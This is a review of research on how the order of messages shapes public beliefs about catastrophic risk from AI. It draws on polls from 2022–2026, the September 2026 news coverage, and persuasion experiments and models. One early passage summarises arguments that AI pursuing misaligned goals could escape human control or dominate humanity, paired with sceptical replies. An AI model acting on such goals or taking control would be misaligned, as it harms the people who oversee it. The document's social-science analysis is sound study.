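# First exposure and prebunking in public beliefs about catastrophic risk from AI

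## The question, and who still meets these arguments for the first time

Catastrophic risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or harm on a similar scale. Many studies use the term existential risk for much the same thing. For decades, the idea was discussed mainly by novelists, film-makers and a small circle of philosophers and computer scientists. By 2026, company heads, politicians and pollsters were arguing about it in public, and many people who had never thought about it before were forming an opinion, often from the first article, video or conversation they came across.

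Psychologists and political scientists have long studied how the order of messages affects what people believe. Their work raises the question of whether people's beliefs about AI risk depend on which side they hear first. Suppose one person hears a careful case that AI could end humanity and, a month later, a careful rebuttal. A second person hears the same two speakers in the opposite order. If the two people end up believing different things, speaking first gives an advantage that doesn't depend on being right.

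Discussions of first impressions tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that a first message changes opinion immediately. Experimenters can test this by showing the message to a random half of a sample and questioning everyone straight afterwards. A stronger claim is that the change lasts, which requires questioning the same people again weeks later. The strongest is that the first message reduces the effect of later messages from the other side. Testing this requires delivering an opposing message too, preferably with the order randomized.

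A message can change opinions immediately, change them lastingly, or prepare people to answer later arguments, and none of these effects implies the others. A frightening video may change viewers' opinions a lot that evening but have no effect left a month later. A leaflet may leave its readers' opinions unchanged and still help them answer an argument they hear next year. Most experiments on AI risk measure only the immediate reaction, so it is easy to read too much into their results.

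### The arguments themselves

The best-known argument for the risk is that developers are building systems that pursue aims on their own, and if these systems become far more capable than people before anyone works out how to make their aims compatible with human welfare, those aims will shape the future instead of human ones. AI Impacts, a research group, has listed ten such arguments and asked readers to vote on how compelling they found each. One compares AI to a second species: humans dominate other animals through better thinking and coordination, so AI that does both better would dominate humans. Others are that developers do not understand the inner mechanisms of the systems they train, that events could move too fast for human choice to matter, or that AI could put other dangerous technologies into more hands. Another is an appeal to authority, since the median AI researcher or forecaster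 often gives extinction or a similar loss of power a probability between 0.4% and 5%.

Sceptics reply that it is unclear why AI should tend towards bad goals. One commenter under the list added that present models learn from human writing and already have a fairly sophisticated grasp of human motives. Superior ability also does not reliably bring control. Elephants are much cleverer than beetles but have not subdued them, and powerful countries mostly do not exterminate weak ones. Companies are more competent than any individual customer, yet customers keep them roughly in line by choosing between them, and might do the same with competing AI systems. People have also used plants and animals for millennia without understanding how they work inside. AI Impacts knows of no group of experts with a demonstrated record of forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

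### Some terms from the study of persuasion

An order effect is a difference in final judgement caused only by the order in which people receive the same messages. Suppose two otherwise similar groups read a warning about AI and a rebuttal, then rate their concern from 0 to 100. If the group that reads the warning first averages 58 and the group that reads the rebuttal first averages 50, the order effect is 8 points. Psychologists call this a primacy effect because the first message had more influence. If the averages were reversed, the later message would have had more influence, and the result would be a recency effect.

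Every message also has a frame, a way of presenting an issue that stresses some considerations over others. A town council can describe the same block of flats as homes for young families or as two hundred more cars on the road past the school, and both descriptions may be true. Similarly, one person may first hear of AI risk as an engineering problem, comparable to aircraft safety, and another as a story about reckless billionaires. Two people can meet the same argument on the same day in different frames, which complicates any talk of "the" first message.

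Inoculation, a metaphor from medicine, means warning people that a persuasive message is coming and refuting a weakened form of it, so that they can resist the full-strength version later. A parent inoculates a teenager by saying, "Your friends will say that one cigarette can't hurt, and here is what you could answer." Prebunking is inoculation applied to expected misinformation. An election office prebunks when it warns voters that texts giving a false closing time for the polls are likely to circulate and explains how to recognise them. Debunking is the same correction made after people have seen the false text. The term "prebunking" fits AI risk awkwardly because much of what people will hear on either side is disputed argument, not misinformation, and anyone who sets out to "prebunk" the other side's case has already decided that it is false.

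Two more terms describe lasting effects a first message might have. Anchoring is the pull of a previously seen number on a later numerical estimate. A used-car buyer who has seen an asking price of £9,000 will usually guess a higher fair value than one who saw £6,000 on the same car, and a stated probability of extinction could similarly influence a newcomer's own estimate. Attitude certainty is how sure a person is of an opinion, measured separately from the opinion. Two voters may prefer the same candidate, but one is firmly decided and the other would switch after one bad debate. An ordinary poll records the same answer for both. If a first message about AI mainly makes people surer of a view they already leaned towards, a study that measures only the view will miss that effect.

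### What "first" can mean after *The Terminator*

Hardly anyone comes to this subject with no prior ideas about it. In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network turns on the people who built it and starts a nuclear war. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers kill almost all of humanity. The Associated Press report *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) called the danger of AI escaping human control "once the stuff of science fiction".

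A film of this sort supplies a conclusion and some memorable pictures, but no reason to think that real systems would or would not behave like the ones on screen. It therefore makes sense to reserve the term first exposure for the first time a person meets a substantive argument about the risk, whether for it or against it. By that definition, someone who has seen every *Terminator* film can still be a newcomer, though one with a picture already in mind. The picture could make the argument more persuasive, because the outcome is easy to imagine, or it could equally well supply an excuse to laugh the argument off. The definition is also imprecise. A headline is hardly a substantive argument and a two-hour podcast surely contains one, but many cases fall in between, and people will not remember those accurately when a researcher asks about them.

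Participants in an experiment may already have met its message in ordinary life, a problem that political scientists call pretreatment. In *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments* (2012), James Druckman and Thomas Leeper reported one study in which they controlled what participants had seen beforehand and another in which the earlier exposure had occurred naturally. They showed that events before an experiment can alter its results.

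The mechanism is easiest to see with invented numbers. Let a warning about AI raise concern by 10 points among people who have never heard it and by nothing among people who have, because it has already done its work on them. If a share *p* of the sample has heard it before, the experimenter will observe an average effect of

(1 − *p*) × 10 + *p* × 0.

With 30% of the sample already familiar with the warning, the average effect is 7 points, which most decent-sized studies would detect. With 80% familiar, it is 2 points, which many studies would report as no effect. The warning affects newcomers equally in both cases, but the experiment estimates the effect of hearing it once more, averaged over people who have already heard it different numbers of times. An experiment may therefore be most likely to find no effect when a message has had its greatest influence outside the laboratory.

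Pretreatment can hide a message's effect only if the earlier exposure changed people's views and the change lasted until the experiment. If the change had worn off, hearing the message again should change their views again. A null result among people who have already heard a message could therefore mean either that it had a lasting effect or that it never had any. To tell which, a researcher needs people who have not heard the message, or an argument so new that nobody has. It therefore matters how many people have yet to hear these arguments.

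### How many people already have the idea

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of the risk, has made the most direct attempt at an answer. Since December 2022 it has asked Americans, without mentioning AI, to list three events that they think could cause human extinction within a century, most probable first. Anyone who lists AI, "robots" or "computers" counts as aware; "technology" is too vague to count. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the share counted as aware across the whole series: 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the summer of 2026.

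The post calls its method rough and the 34% not very meaningful by itself. Some participants plainly did not take the questions seriously, and some contradicted themselves. Each sample had about 300 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in studies, and they probably spend more time online than most Americans. The survey also cannot show whether a participant who wrote "robots" was thinking of an argument about misaligned goals or of the Terminator films, so the result depends on how such answers were coded.

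With samples of 300, chance can shift a figure of 24% or 34% by about five points either way. Chance could therefore explain the three-point rise between April 2023 and April 2024, but it probably doesn't explain the ten-point rise since December 2025. The post's title also claims that the curve is steepening. Awareness rose by a little under half a point a month between April 2024 and December 2025 and by more than one point a month afterwards, but with so few participants at each date, the difference between those rates could be due to chance. The author labels the faster rise as speculative and suspects that progress in AI and a summer of news about "rogue AI" caused it.

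Pollsters who name the risk in the question get much larger numbers. In April 2023, when 12% of the Observatory's participants thought of AI unprompted, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would end the human race. Nineteen per cent were very concerned and another 27% somewhat concerned, 46% in all. YouGov (2023) put the total at 43% that November, and the trade publication MarketingProfs reported 36% from YouGov's survey of late November and early December 2024. YouGov (2025) then recorded 37% in March and 43% in June. Between the spring of 2023 and the end of 2024, spontaneous mentions edged up while prompted concern fell by ten points, so the two questions do not measure the same thing.

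The gap is partly due to memory, since the open question requires people to think of AI themselves, while the closed one names it and asks for a reaction. It is also partly due to the limit of three answers, because a person may take AI risk seriously and still list three other risks instead. When readers raised the limit as a problem with the December survey, the Existential Risk Observatory answered that most people find human extinction almost absurd, and that hardly anyone has three other serious extinction worries. That is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with YouGov's 2023 finding that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did.

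How "concerned" people say they are is also an unreliable guide to how likely they think extinction is. Someone who gives it a 1% chance can reasonably be very concerned, while a fatalist who gives it 30% may not be. Asking for probabilities does not obviously help. The Existential Risk Observatory tried that too, and found that many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they did not see AI as an existential risk at all.

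A harsher explanation is that many respondents make up an answer on the spot. One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* argued that polls about a concept people know nothing about will always produce answers, and that those answers are easily swayed and do not lead anyone to act. Some poll results fit this explanation. In 2026 YouGov found that 41% were concerned that *a technology* would end the human race, about the same as the 43% who were concerned about AI a year or so before. The figure for a technology should be at least as high as the one for AI, and probably a good deal higher, because anyone who fears that AI will end the human race must also fear that a technology will. In a Yahoo and YouGov survey of October 2025, reported by Android Central (2025), most respondents thought it likely that AI would one day destroy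 humanity, while 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. One can hold both views, for instance by expecting people to misuse AI that is less intelligent than they are, but it seems doubtful that so many respondents had reasoned this way.

The clearest sign of shallow belief comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked two other issues higher. This does not prove that they were insincere, since people do rank distant dangers below grocery prices, but it suggests that for many of them the belief was new, weak or unconnected to their other views. One would expect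 a first serious argument to have the most effect on people who hold the belief in this way.

### September 2026

In the second week of September 2026, catastrophic risk from AI filled the news. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) recounts how a researcher resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a long essay urging the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it. By 15 September, National Public Radio was running an explainer, *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026), on the premise that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged within a week. President Trump dismissed the warnings.

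Public First polled 2,064 adults for the news outlet Politico on 13–15 September, while the story was still running. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The table shows these results alongside the earlier ones.

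| When | Source | What respondents said | Share | Before or after the September coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% | Before |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | Jain | Likely that humanity goes extinct because of AI (registered voters) | 27% | Before |
| Summer 2026, online by 30 August | Existential Risk Observatory | AI named, unprompted, among three likely causes of extinction | 34% | Before |
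| 13–15 September 2026 | Anadolu Agency, for Politico's poll | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | During |
| Released 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | After |
| Reported 8 October 2026 | Ortutay and Sanders | Extremely or very important that government keeps AI under human control | About 80% | After |

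The percentages in the column cannot be read as a trend in public opinion, because the questions were worded differently. More people will agree that AI "could potentially threaten human survival" than that it "will cause the end of the human race", and some who would never have said "likely" will agree to "moderate risk". The difference between a June figure and a September one therefore mixes the effect of the news with the effect of the question, in unknown proportions. Quinnipiac did repeat one question from March 2026, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answer had barely changed, with 53% expecting more harm. That is evidence against the idea that the coverage made people more negative about AI in general, but it leaves open whether the coverage changed beliefs about catastrophe, since the question was about daily life and not extinction.

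Opinion had also begun to divide by politics. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion had guessed that AI risk would eventually become a liberal cause, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* supports that guess so far: concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also shows a political gap on a more general question. In its poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI very serious. Some people may therefore have already associated the first argument they met about catastrophic risk with a party, which would make any lasting effect of that argument hard to separate from party loyalty.

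People who first heard the case for catastrophe in September were quite likely to hear it from AI leaders, whom most Americans distrusted but many thought sincere. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in those leaders. About half of the Politico sample believed that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

American samples recruited for experiments after mid-September 2026 contain far fewer people to whom the claim is new, so a weak result from such a sample needs more careful interpretation than the same result from 2023. Some newcomers remain, including teenagers, people who avoid the news and presumably many people outside the United States, where none of these polls took place. There may be a larger group that the polls cannot detect. People who saw only the headlines in September learned that a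 researcher had resigned and that several famous executives were worried. They know the claim and who makes it, but may not have heard any reason to believe or doubt it.

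## When the first of two opposing messages wins, and when the last one does

### Why order should not matter

According to probability theory, two people who start with the same belief and hear the same evidence in different orders should finish with the same belief.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, is easiest to apply with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A person who follows the rule multiplies their odds by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence, which is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

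Suppose someone gives an AI catastrophe a 20% chance, which is odds of 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25. A warning with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 0.75, a probability of about 43%. A month later, a rebuttal with a ratio of 1/3 returns the odds to 0.25 and the probability to 20%. If the rebuttal comes first, the odds fall to about 0.083, a probability of about 8%, and the warning then brings them back to 0.25. The person is much more worried during the month between the messages if the warning comes first, but the final belief is 20% either way.

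This example treats the two arguments as independent, but real arguments often overlap. If both speakers rely on the same survey of AI researchers, the listener learns less from it the second time. The order then affects how far each argument moves the listener, but a consistent reasoner still ends with the same belief, because the final odds must fit both arguments together.

Order can legitimately affect beliefs when it changes what people learn. A rebuttal may make little sense to someone who hasn't heard the argument it answers. People may look for more evidence after the first message, so groups that hear the messages in different orders may end up knowing different things. In a live debate, the second speaker can reply to the first, so swapping the speakers would change what both say. Experimenters avoid most of these complications by giving everyone the same fixed texts. If the groups'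 beliefs still differ at the end, at least one group has departed from the Bayesian standard, although the difference alone doesn't show which.

People might give too little weight to what they already believed. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* tests this by showing participants coloured beads drawn one at a time from a hidden box and asking them to estimate which of two boxes it is. Someone who discounts their existing belief a little at every step discounts the oldest evidence most, because it has gone through the most steps. Suppose the person in the example keeps only 80% of their existing belief, measured as the logarithm of the odds, each time they hear something new. They then finish at about 25% if the rebuttal comes last and about 34% if the warning does. In two online studies, participants gave recent beads more weight. But nobody has a stake in beads,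 and a red bead means the same thing whether it comes first or eighth, which may not be true of an argument.

### Early findings of primacy, and the first doubts

Frederick Lund proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion" in 1925, after finding that the arguments people encountered first influenced their final position more than later ones. In 1946 Solomon Asch found a similar effect in judgements of character. He described a person to one group as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious, and read the same words to another group in reverse order. The group that heard "intelligent" first formed the better impression. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* cites this result as a well-known example of a primacy effect.

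Asch thought that the early words changed the meaning of the later ones. "Critical" sounds like good judgement in an intelligent person and like fault-finding in an envious one. Linne, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2022) developed this idea into a general theory in *Sequential information processing in persuasion*. They propose that people draw inferences from the first information they receive, resist changing those inferences, and interpret later information to fit them. If the later information can't be made to fit, a contrast effect may follow. Someone whose first article persuaded them that warnings about AI are marketing could read an executive's later warning as more marketing. A warning from a researcher who had given up a large salary to make it would be harder to read that way, and might seem more striking because the reader had expected marketing.

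By 1957, Carl Hovland, who led a programme of persuasion research at Yale, and his colleagues had cast doubt on Lund's law by often finding recency effects as well. Krugman (1965), writing about advertising, quotes Hovland's conclusion that order had more influence on people with "relatively weak desires for understanding". Krugman also reports Hovland's finding that both primacy and recency effects were larger for material in which people had little personal involvement. Hovland's group also suspected that primacy might come partly from commitment, because people who state an opinion after hearing only one side may then feel bound to it.

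### Miller and Campbell's trial

Norman Miller and Donald Campbell proposed in 1959 that timing explains why the same two messages could produce primacy in one study and recency in another. According to LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*, they edited the transcripts of a court case in which the plaintiff sought damages over a defective vaporizer. They put the material supporting the plaintiff in one block and the material supporting the defendant in another, so that they could present either side first.

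They then varied two delays. Participants received the second block either straight after the first or a week later, and gave their judgement either immediately after the second block or a week after it. They tested both orders of presentation in each of the four timing conditions.

Miller and Campbell based their predictions on what psychologists knew about forgetting. People forget new material quickly at first and then more slowly, so a message might lose most of its influence within days and very little after that. Miller and Campbell drew a forgetting curve for each message and assumed the first message had a small lasting advantage, so its curve levelled off slightly higher. The table illustrates the four conditions with invented strengths. A fresh message has a strength of 100. The first message falls to 40 after one week and 32 after two, while the second falls to 30 after one week.

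| Time between the two sides | Time from the second side to the judgement | Strength of the first side | Strength of the second side | What Miller and Campbell found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 100 | No clear order effect |
| None | One week | 40 | 30 | Primacy |
| One week | None | 40 | 100 | Recency |
| One week | One week | 32 | 30 | No clear order effect |

When participants receive both sides together and judge a week later, both messages have had the same time to fade, and the first one's small advantage shows. When a week separates the two sides and participants judge immediately after the second, the second message wins easily because it is fresh and the first has already lost most of its strength. If they judge a week after the second message instead, it has faded too, and little difference remains.

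In this explanation, forgetting alone can produce recency but not primacy. If both messages faded along the same curve, the second could never be weaker than the first, because it is never older. Primacy therefore depends on the assumed advantage of the first message. Miller and Campbell also measured what participants remembered of the case, and found that memory didn't account for the participants' opinions. They agreed with Hovland that the answer might lie in how readily people accepted the arguments, not in how well they remembered them.

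The condition that produced primacy resembles hearing a two-sided podcast about AI risk and giving an opinion a week later, while the one that produced recency resembles reading a warning in September, then reading a rebuttal in October and answering a pollster that evening. Most people probably hear the two sides at different times and give an opinion at some unrelated later date, if anyone asks them at all. Their situation is closest to the condition with both delays, in which order made no clear difference.

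Timing alone cannot explain which message wins, because different experiments in which people judge soon after receiving all the information have found primacy, recency and no order effect. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, which mathematically models how people influence one another's opinions, describes order effects as largely established but their direction as much less clear. Later researchers tried to explain these differing results by how people combine evidence and how carefully they think about it.

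### Adjusting a belief one argument at a time

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the most influential model of the process in 1992. It starts from a person's current belief, which they call an anchor, though it need not be a number that anyone else has suggested. Each new piece of evidence moves the belief up or down, and the result becomes the anchor for the next piece. For judgements about whether a claim is true, the formula is

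*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *w*ₖ × *s*(*x*ₖ).

Here *S*ₖ₋₁ is the belief before the new evidence and *S*ₖ the belief after it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The term *s*(*x*ₖ) is the strength of the evidence as the person sees it, from −1 for the strongest possible evidence against the claim to +1 for the strongest possible evidence in favour. The weight *w*ₖ depends on the current belief:

- for evidence against the claim, *w*ₖ = α × *S*ₖ₋₁;
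- for evidence in favour, *w*ₖ = β × (1 − *S*ₖ₋₁).

The constants α and β are the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence. At 0 they ignore the evidence, and at 1 they respond to it fully. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe the weights as a contrast or surprise effect. The more firmly people believe something, the more they lower that belief after negative evidence and the less they raise it after positive evidence.

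Suppose someone starts with a belief of 0.20 that AI will cause a catastrophe. They hear an argument for this claim with a strength of +0.5 and an argument against it with a strength of −0.5, and both sensitivities are 1.

If the argument for the claim comes first, the belief rises to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.60. Because the belief is now higher, the argument against the claim lowers it by more, to 0.60 − 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30.

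If the argument against the claim comes first, the belief falls only to 0.20 − 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10, because it was already low. The argument for the claim then raises it to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55.

The final beliefs differ by 25 points, and in each case the last argument wins. Whatever the starting belief, the gap equals the product of the two strengths and the two sensitivities, here 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.25. If both arguments had a strength of only 0.2, the gap would be 4 points, and a study would need a large sample to detect it.

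Both final beliefs are also higher than the initial 0.20, even though the arguments are equally strong, because a belief that starts low has more room to rise than to fall. Someone who starts at 0.80 would end at 0.45 or 0.70, below their starting point in either order. If the model is right, hearing one good argument from each side tends to move people towards the middle, so a newcomer who thought the risk was remote would end up more worried whichever side spoke first.

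According to Ibrahim and Shehata, the model predicts strong recency effects for conflicting evidence and no order effect when all the evidence points the same way. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experiments that tested the model by comparing different people and by comparing the same people across tasks. Participants showed recency effects when the evidence conflicted, and these effects were larger when the conflicting pieces were further apart in value, as the formula implies. Training to help participants understand the task did not remove the effect.

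Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy when people hear a short, simple set of messages and form a single judgement at the end. People may then start from the first message and adjust once for everything that followed, which gives the first message an advantage. If the material is complicated, they may update their judgement after each message without being asked to, which makes recency more likely.

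A long series of messages can also produce primacy, because people get tired and become less sensitive to new evidence. In the AI example, suppose sensitivity falls from 1 for the first argument to one third for the second. The person who hears the argument for the claim first now finishes at 0.50 and the one who hears it last at 0.25, so the first argument wins by 25 points. With these numbers, the advantage shifts from the last argument to the first when sensitivity to the second falls below two thirds, so a moderate loss of attention would be enough.

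### How hard people think

Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994), in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, tested whether the effect of message order depends on how carefully people think about the messages. Their two experiments varied the order of opposing messages and the personal relevance of the topic, since people usually think harder about a proposal that would affect them. The first message had more influence on the final judgement in conditions that encouraged careful thought, while the last had more influence in conditions that encouraged little thought.

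Haugtvedt and Wegener explain the difference by the strength of the attitude that the first message creates. Someone who has thought through an argument and accepted it has reasons ready when the opposing message arrives, while someone who has skimmed it has only a vague leaning that the next message can easily replace. *Making judgments in a two-sequence cue environment* reports three consumer studies with results consistent with this explanation. Participants judged a product from one strong and one weak sign of its quality. They rated it more highly when the strong sign came first, but if the researchers distracted them, they rated it more highly when the strong sign came last.

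This seems to conflict with Hogarth and Einhorn's tired reader, who favours the first message because of inattention. The two accounts are compatible if the timing of inattention matters. A reader who concentrates on the first message and then loses interest should show primacy, while one who concentrates on neither should be influenced mostly by the last. Haugtvedt and Wegener's results are harder to reconcile with Hovland, who thought that order mattered most for people with little desire to understand. The results suggest that order matters for both careful and careless readers, but in opposite directions.

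If half of a sample shows a primacy effect of 8 points and the other half a recency effect of 8 points, the two cancel out and the average is zero, even though order influenced everyone. An experiment on AI risk that reported only the average could miss this, so it would be worth measuring how relevant participants find the subject. Few voters in Jain's poll counted AI among their most important issues. Haugtvedt and Wegener's account implies that the other voters would be more likely to follow the last message than the first, although the news of September 2026 may have made the subject seem more relevant to some of them.

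### The effect of asking for an opinion in between

Three recent experiments published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* suggest that asking a question between two opposing messages can create an order effect. All 1,124 participants believed that homeopathy worked better than a placebo. Those who read both messages saw one text about individual studies that supported their belief and another about the scientific consensus that homeopathy works no better than a placebo.

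In the first two experiments, participants rated the trustworthiness of research on homeopathy after each text. Those who read the supportive studies first and the consensus against homeopathy last were more likely to say at the end that homeopathy didn't work, by 16 percentage points in one experiment and 15 in the other. The consensus had more influence when it came last, which is a recency effect.

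The third experiment, with 516 people, repeated this comparison and added groups who answered no questions between the texts. Among people who answered questions, reading the supportive studies first raised the share who gave up their belief by 18 percentage points. Among those who did not, it lowered that share by 3 points, which chance could easily explain.

The researchers attribute the result to a wish to be consistent. Participants who first read about studies favouring homeopathy said that research on homeopathy was trustworthy. When they then learned that this same research, taken as a whole, contradicted their belief, they found it awkward to dismiss what they had just praised. Participants who read about the consensus first could call the research untrustworthy from the start. The result also fits Hogarth and Einhorn's model, because a question after each text makes people update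 step by step, which should favour recency. But the model predicts primacy when people judge only at the end, at least for simple material, and the experiment found no order effect in that case. This matches what Miller and Campbell found when there were no delays.

Hovland's group expected people who had stated an opinion early to stick to it. Commitment had the opposite effect here, because these participants had committed themselves to trusting a body of research, and that trust led some of them to abandon the opinion. What people commit to may therefore matter as much as whether they commit. Someone who reads a warning about AI and posts that the danger is real may defend that conclusion against a rebuttal, while someone who posts that AI researchers are worth listening to might find a rebuttal from an AI researcher harder to ignore.

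The experiments did not give the two sides equal evidence, since a scientific consensus is far stronger evidence than a few isolated studies. Participants also could choose only belief, disbelief or "no idea", so a small change in confidence would not have been detected.

### AI summaries placed before or after other material

Many people now first read about a subject in an AI-written summary at the top of a web page, so page design partly determines the order in which they see messages. Two recent experiments, neither about AI risk, randomized where the summary appeared.

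*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,004 American adults recruited in April 2025. Each participant saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed twelve results in random order, four stressing benefits, four stressing harms and four neutral. Some participants also saw an AI summary of only the benefits or only the harms, placed at the top or in the middle of the page.

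A summary changed attitudes whether it appeared at the top or in the middle. On a six-point scale, participants who saw a summary of the benefits were about 0.38 points more favourable than those who saw no summary, and those who saw a summary of the harms were about 0.40 points less favourable. Placement mattered less. A summary of harms lowered attitudes by about a quarter of a point more at the top than in the middle. For benefits, the difference was 0.15 points, which could be due to chance. Together, the placement effects on attitudes were statistically significant but accounted for only about 0.4% of the variation. Placement did not significantly affect what participants intended to do or which policies they supported.

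The data weakly suggest that placement matters more for newcomers to a topic, as one would expect. Among participants less familiar with their topic, a summary of benefits influenced attitudes significantly more at the top than in the middle. However, the direct test of whether familiarity changed the placement effect was not significant (*p* = 0.12), and the summaries of harms showed no such pattern. Participants also rated their familiarity after seeing the page, so the page may have influenced their ratings.

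The second experiment found a much larger effect. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans to consider buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants read each product's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order. The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative, so they disagreed for half of the products. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale at every stage.

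At an average prior rating, the AI summary moved attitudes in its own direction by about 0.89 points when it came before the reviews and by 0.39 points when it came after them. For willingness to buy, the figures were 0.82 and 0.38. Actual reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the summary came first, negative summaries moved attitudes by roughly 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 for positive ones, possibly because the product descriptions had already made a good impression and left more room for ratings to fall than to rise.

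These figures probably overstate how much order matters when two messages conflict, because the summary and the reviews agreed for half of the products, which left the second source less to change. Even so, position alone doesn't easily explain the pattern, because the reviews didn't lose influence when they came second. Participants rated the product after every stage, which should have favoured the later source under Hogarth and Einhorn's model, but that source did well only when it consisted of reviews. Trust may explain the difference, since participants ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, and several wrote that they preferred to listen to people.

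Participants' rankings did not always match their behaviour. They ranked the AI summary above the reviews for only about 16% of the products, but the summary changed their ratings more than the reviews did for 27–28%. People who distrust a first source may still be influenced by it without noticing.

Both experiments also showed every participant the rest of the material. On a real website, a reader satisfied with the summary can leave before reaching the reviews, and would then see only the first message.

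## What people read after the first message

Miller and Campbell's participants learned nothing more about the case in the week between the two sides' arguments. Outside a laboratory, someone who has just read a warning about AI can search for more, come across more without searching, or never think about it again. What people read between the two messages may matter more than the order of the messages.

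### Messages that arrive weeks apart

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how opinions on public policy respond when people receive opposing messages some time apart. The issues were the Patriot Act, which widened the US government's surveillance powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and proposals to limit urban sprawl. Participants first read an argument for or against the policy. Days or weeks later they read another, often from the opposite side. For example, they might first read that limiting sprawl would preserve open space, and later that it would raise housing costs.

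People's opinions usually followed the later frame. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, report that people who read about open space and then about housing costs ended up opposing limits on sprawl. Chong and Druckman's explanation, which is close to Miller and Campbell's, is that earlier arguments become harder to recall, so people rely on what they read last. This recency effect was weaker for the Patriot Act. People who formed a strong opinion after the first frame mostly kept it, which fits Haugtvedt and Wegener's account of careful readers.

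Druckman and colleagues see a similar pattern in research on election campaigns. Early advertisements in the 2006 Texas governor's race won voters over immediately, but those voters soon returned to their earlier preferences. Presidential advertising also lost its effect quickly, except among the best-informed voters, who are probably the most likely to look for more information.

### When readers choose their own articles

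Researchers who study opinion over time usually try to keep participants away from other information between sessions so they can tell what caused a change. This also prevents much of what people ordinarily do after hearing about something. Druckman and colleagues ran an experiment that allowed some of that behavior.

The 547 participants were Northwestern University students and other adults from the area. The study ran from November 2010 to February 2011, within a year of Congress passing a major health care reform. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate whether the government should insure everyone or leave medical bills to individuals and private insurers, with higher numbers meaning more support for government insurance.

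There were four sessions, a week apart. In the first, some participants read two articles that supported universal coverage by describing inequalities in access to care, and others read two that opposed it because of the cost. In the last session they read two articles from the opposite side. An earlier test had found the two frames about equally effective. In the two sessions in between, the researchers randomly gave participants one of three things to read:

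- eight articles on nonpolitical subjects, such as the problems with 3-D films;
- four new articles with the same frame as in the first session, and four nonpolitical ones;
- a page of 35 headlines, with fifteen minutes to read whatever they liked, or nothing.

Four articles on the page of headlines used the frame from the first session, and four used the opposing frame. The remaining 27 covered different aspects of health care, other political issues or nonpolitical topics. The headlines made each article's subject and slant clear.

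| Reading in the middle two sessions | Frame in the first session | Support after the first session | Support after the last session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonpolitical articles | Inequality (for) | 5.43 | 4.47 |
| Nonpolitical articles | Cost (against) | 3.75 | 5.35 |
| First frame repeated | Inequality (for) | 5.63 | 5.40 |
| First frame repeated | Cost (against) | 3.50 | 3.82 |
| Free choice | Inequality (for) | 5.56 | 5.19 |
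| Free choice | Cost (against) | 3.74 | 3.95 |
| Nonpolitical articles | Neither (control group) | 4.90 | 4.95 |

Among participants who read only nonpolitical articles in between, those who had started with the case for universal coverage finished 0.88 points less supportive than those who had started with the case against it, a recency effect like Chong and Druckman's. Among participants who chose what to read, those who had started with the case for universal coverage finished 1.24 points more supportive. When the researchers repeated the first frame, the gap was 1.58 points in the same direction.

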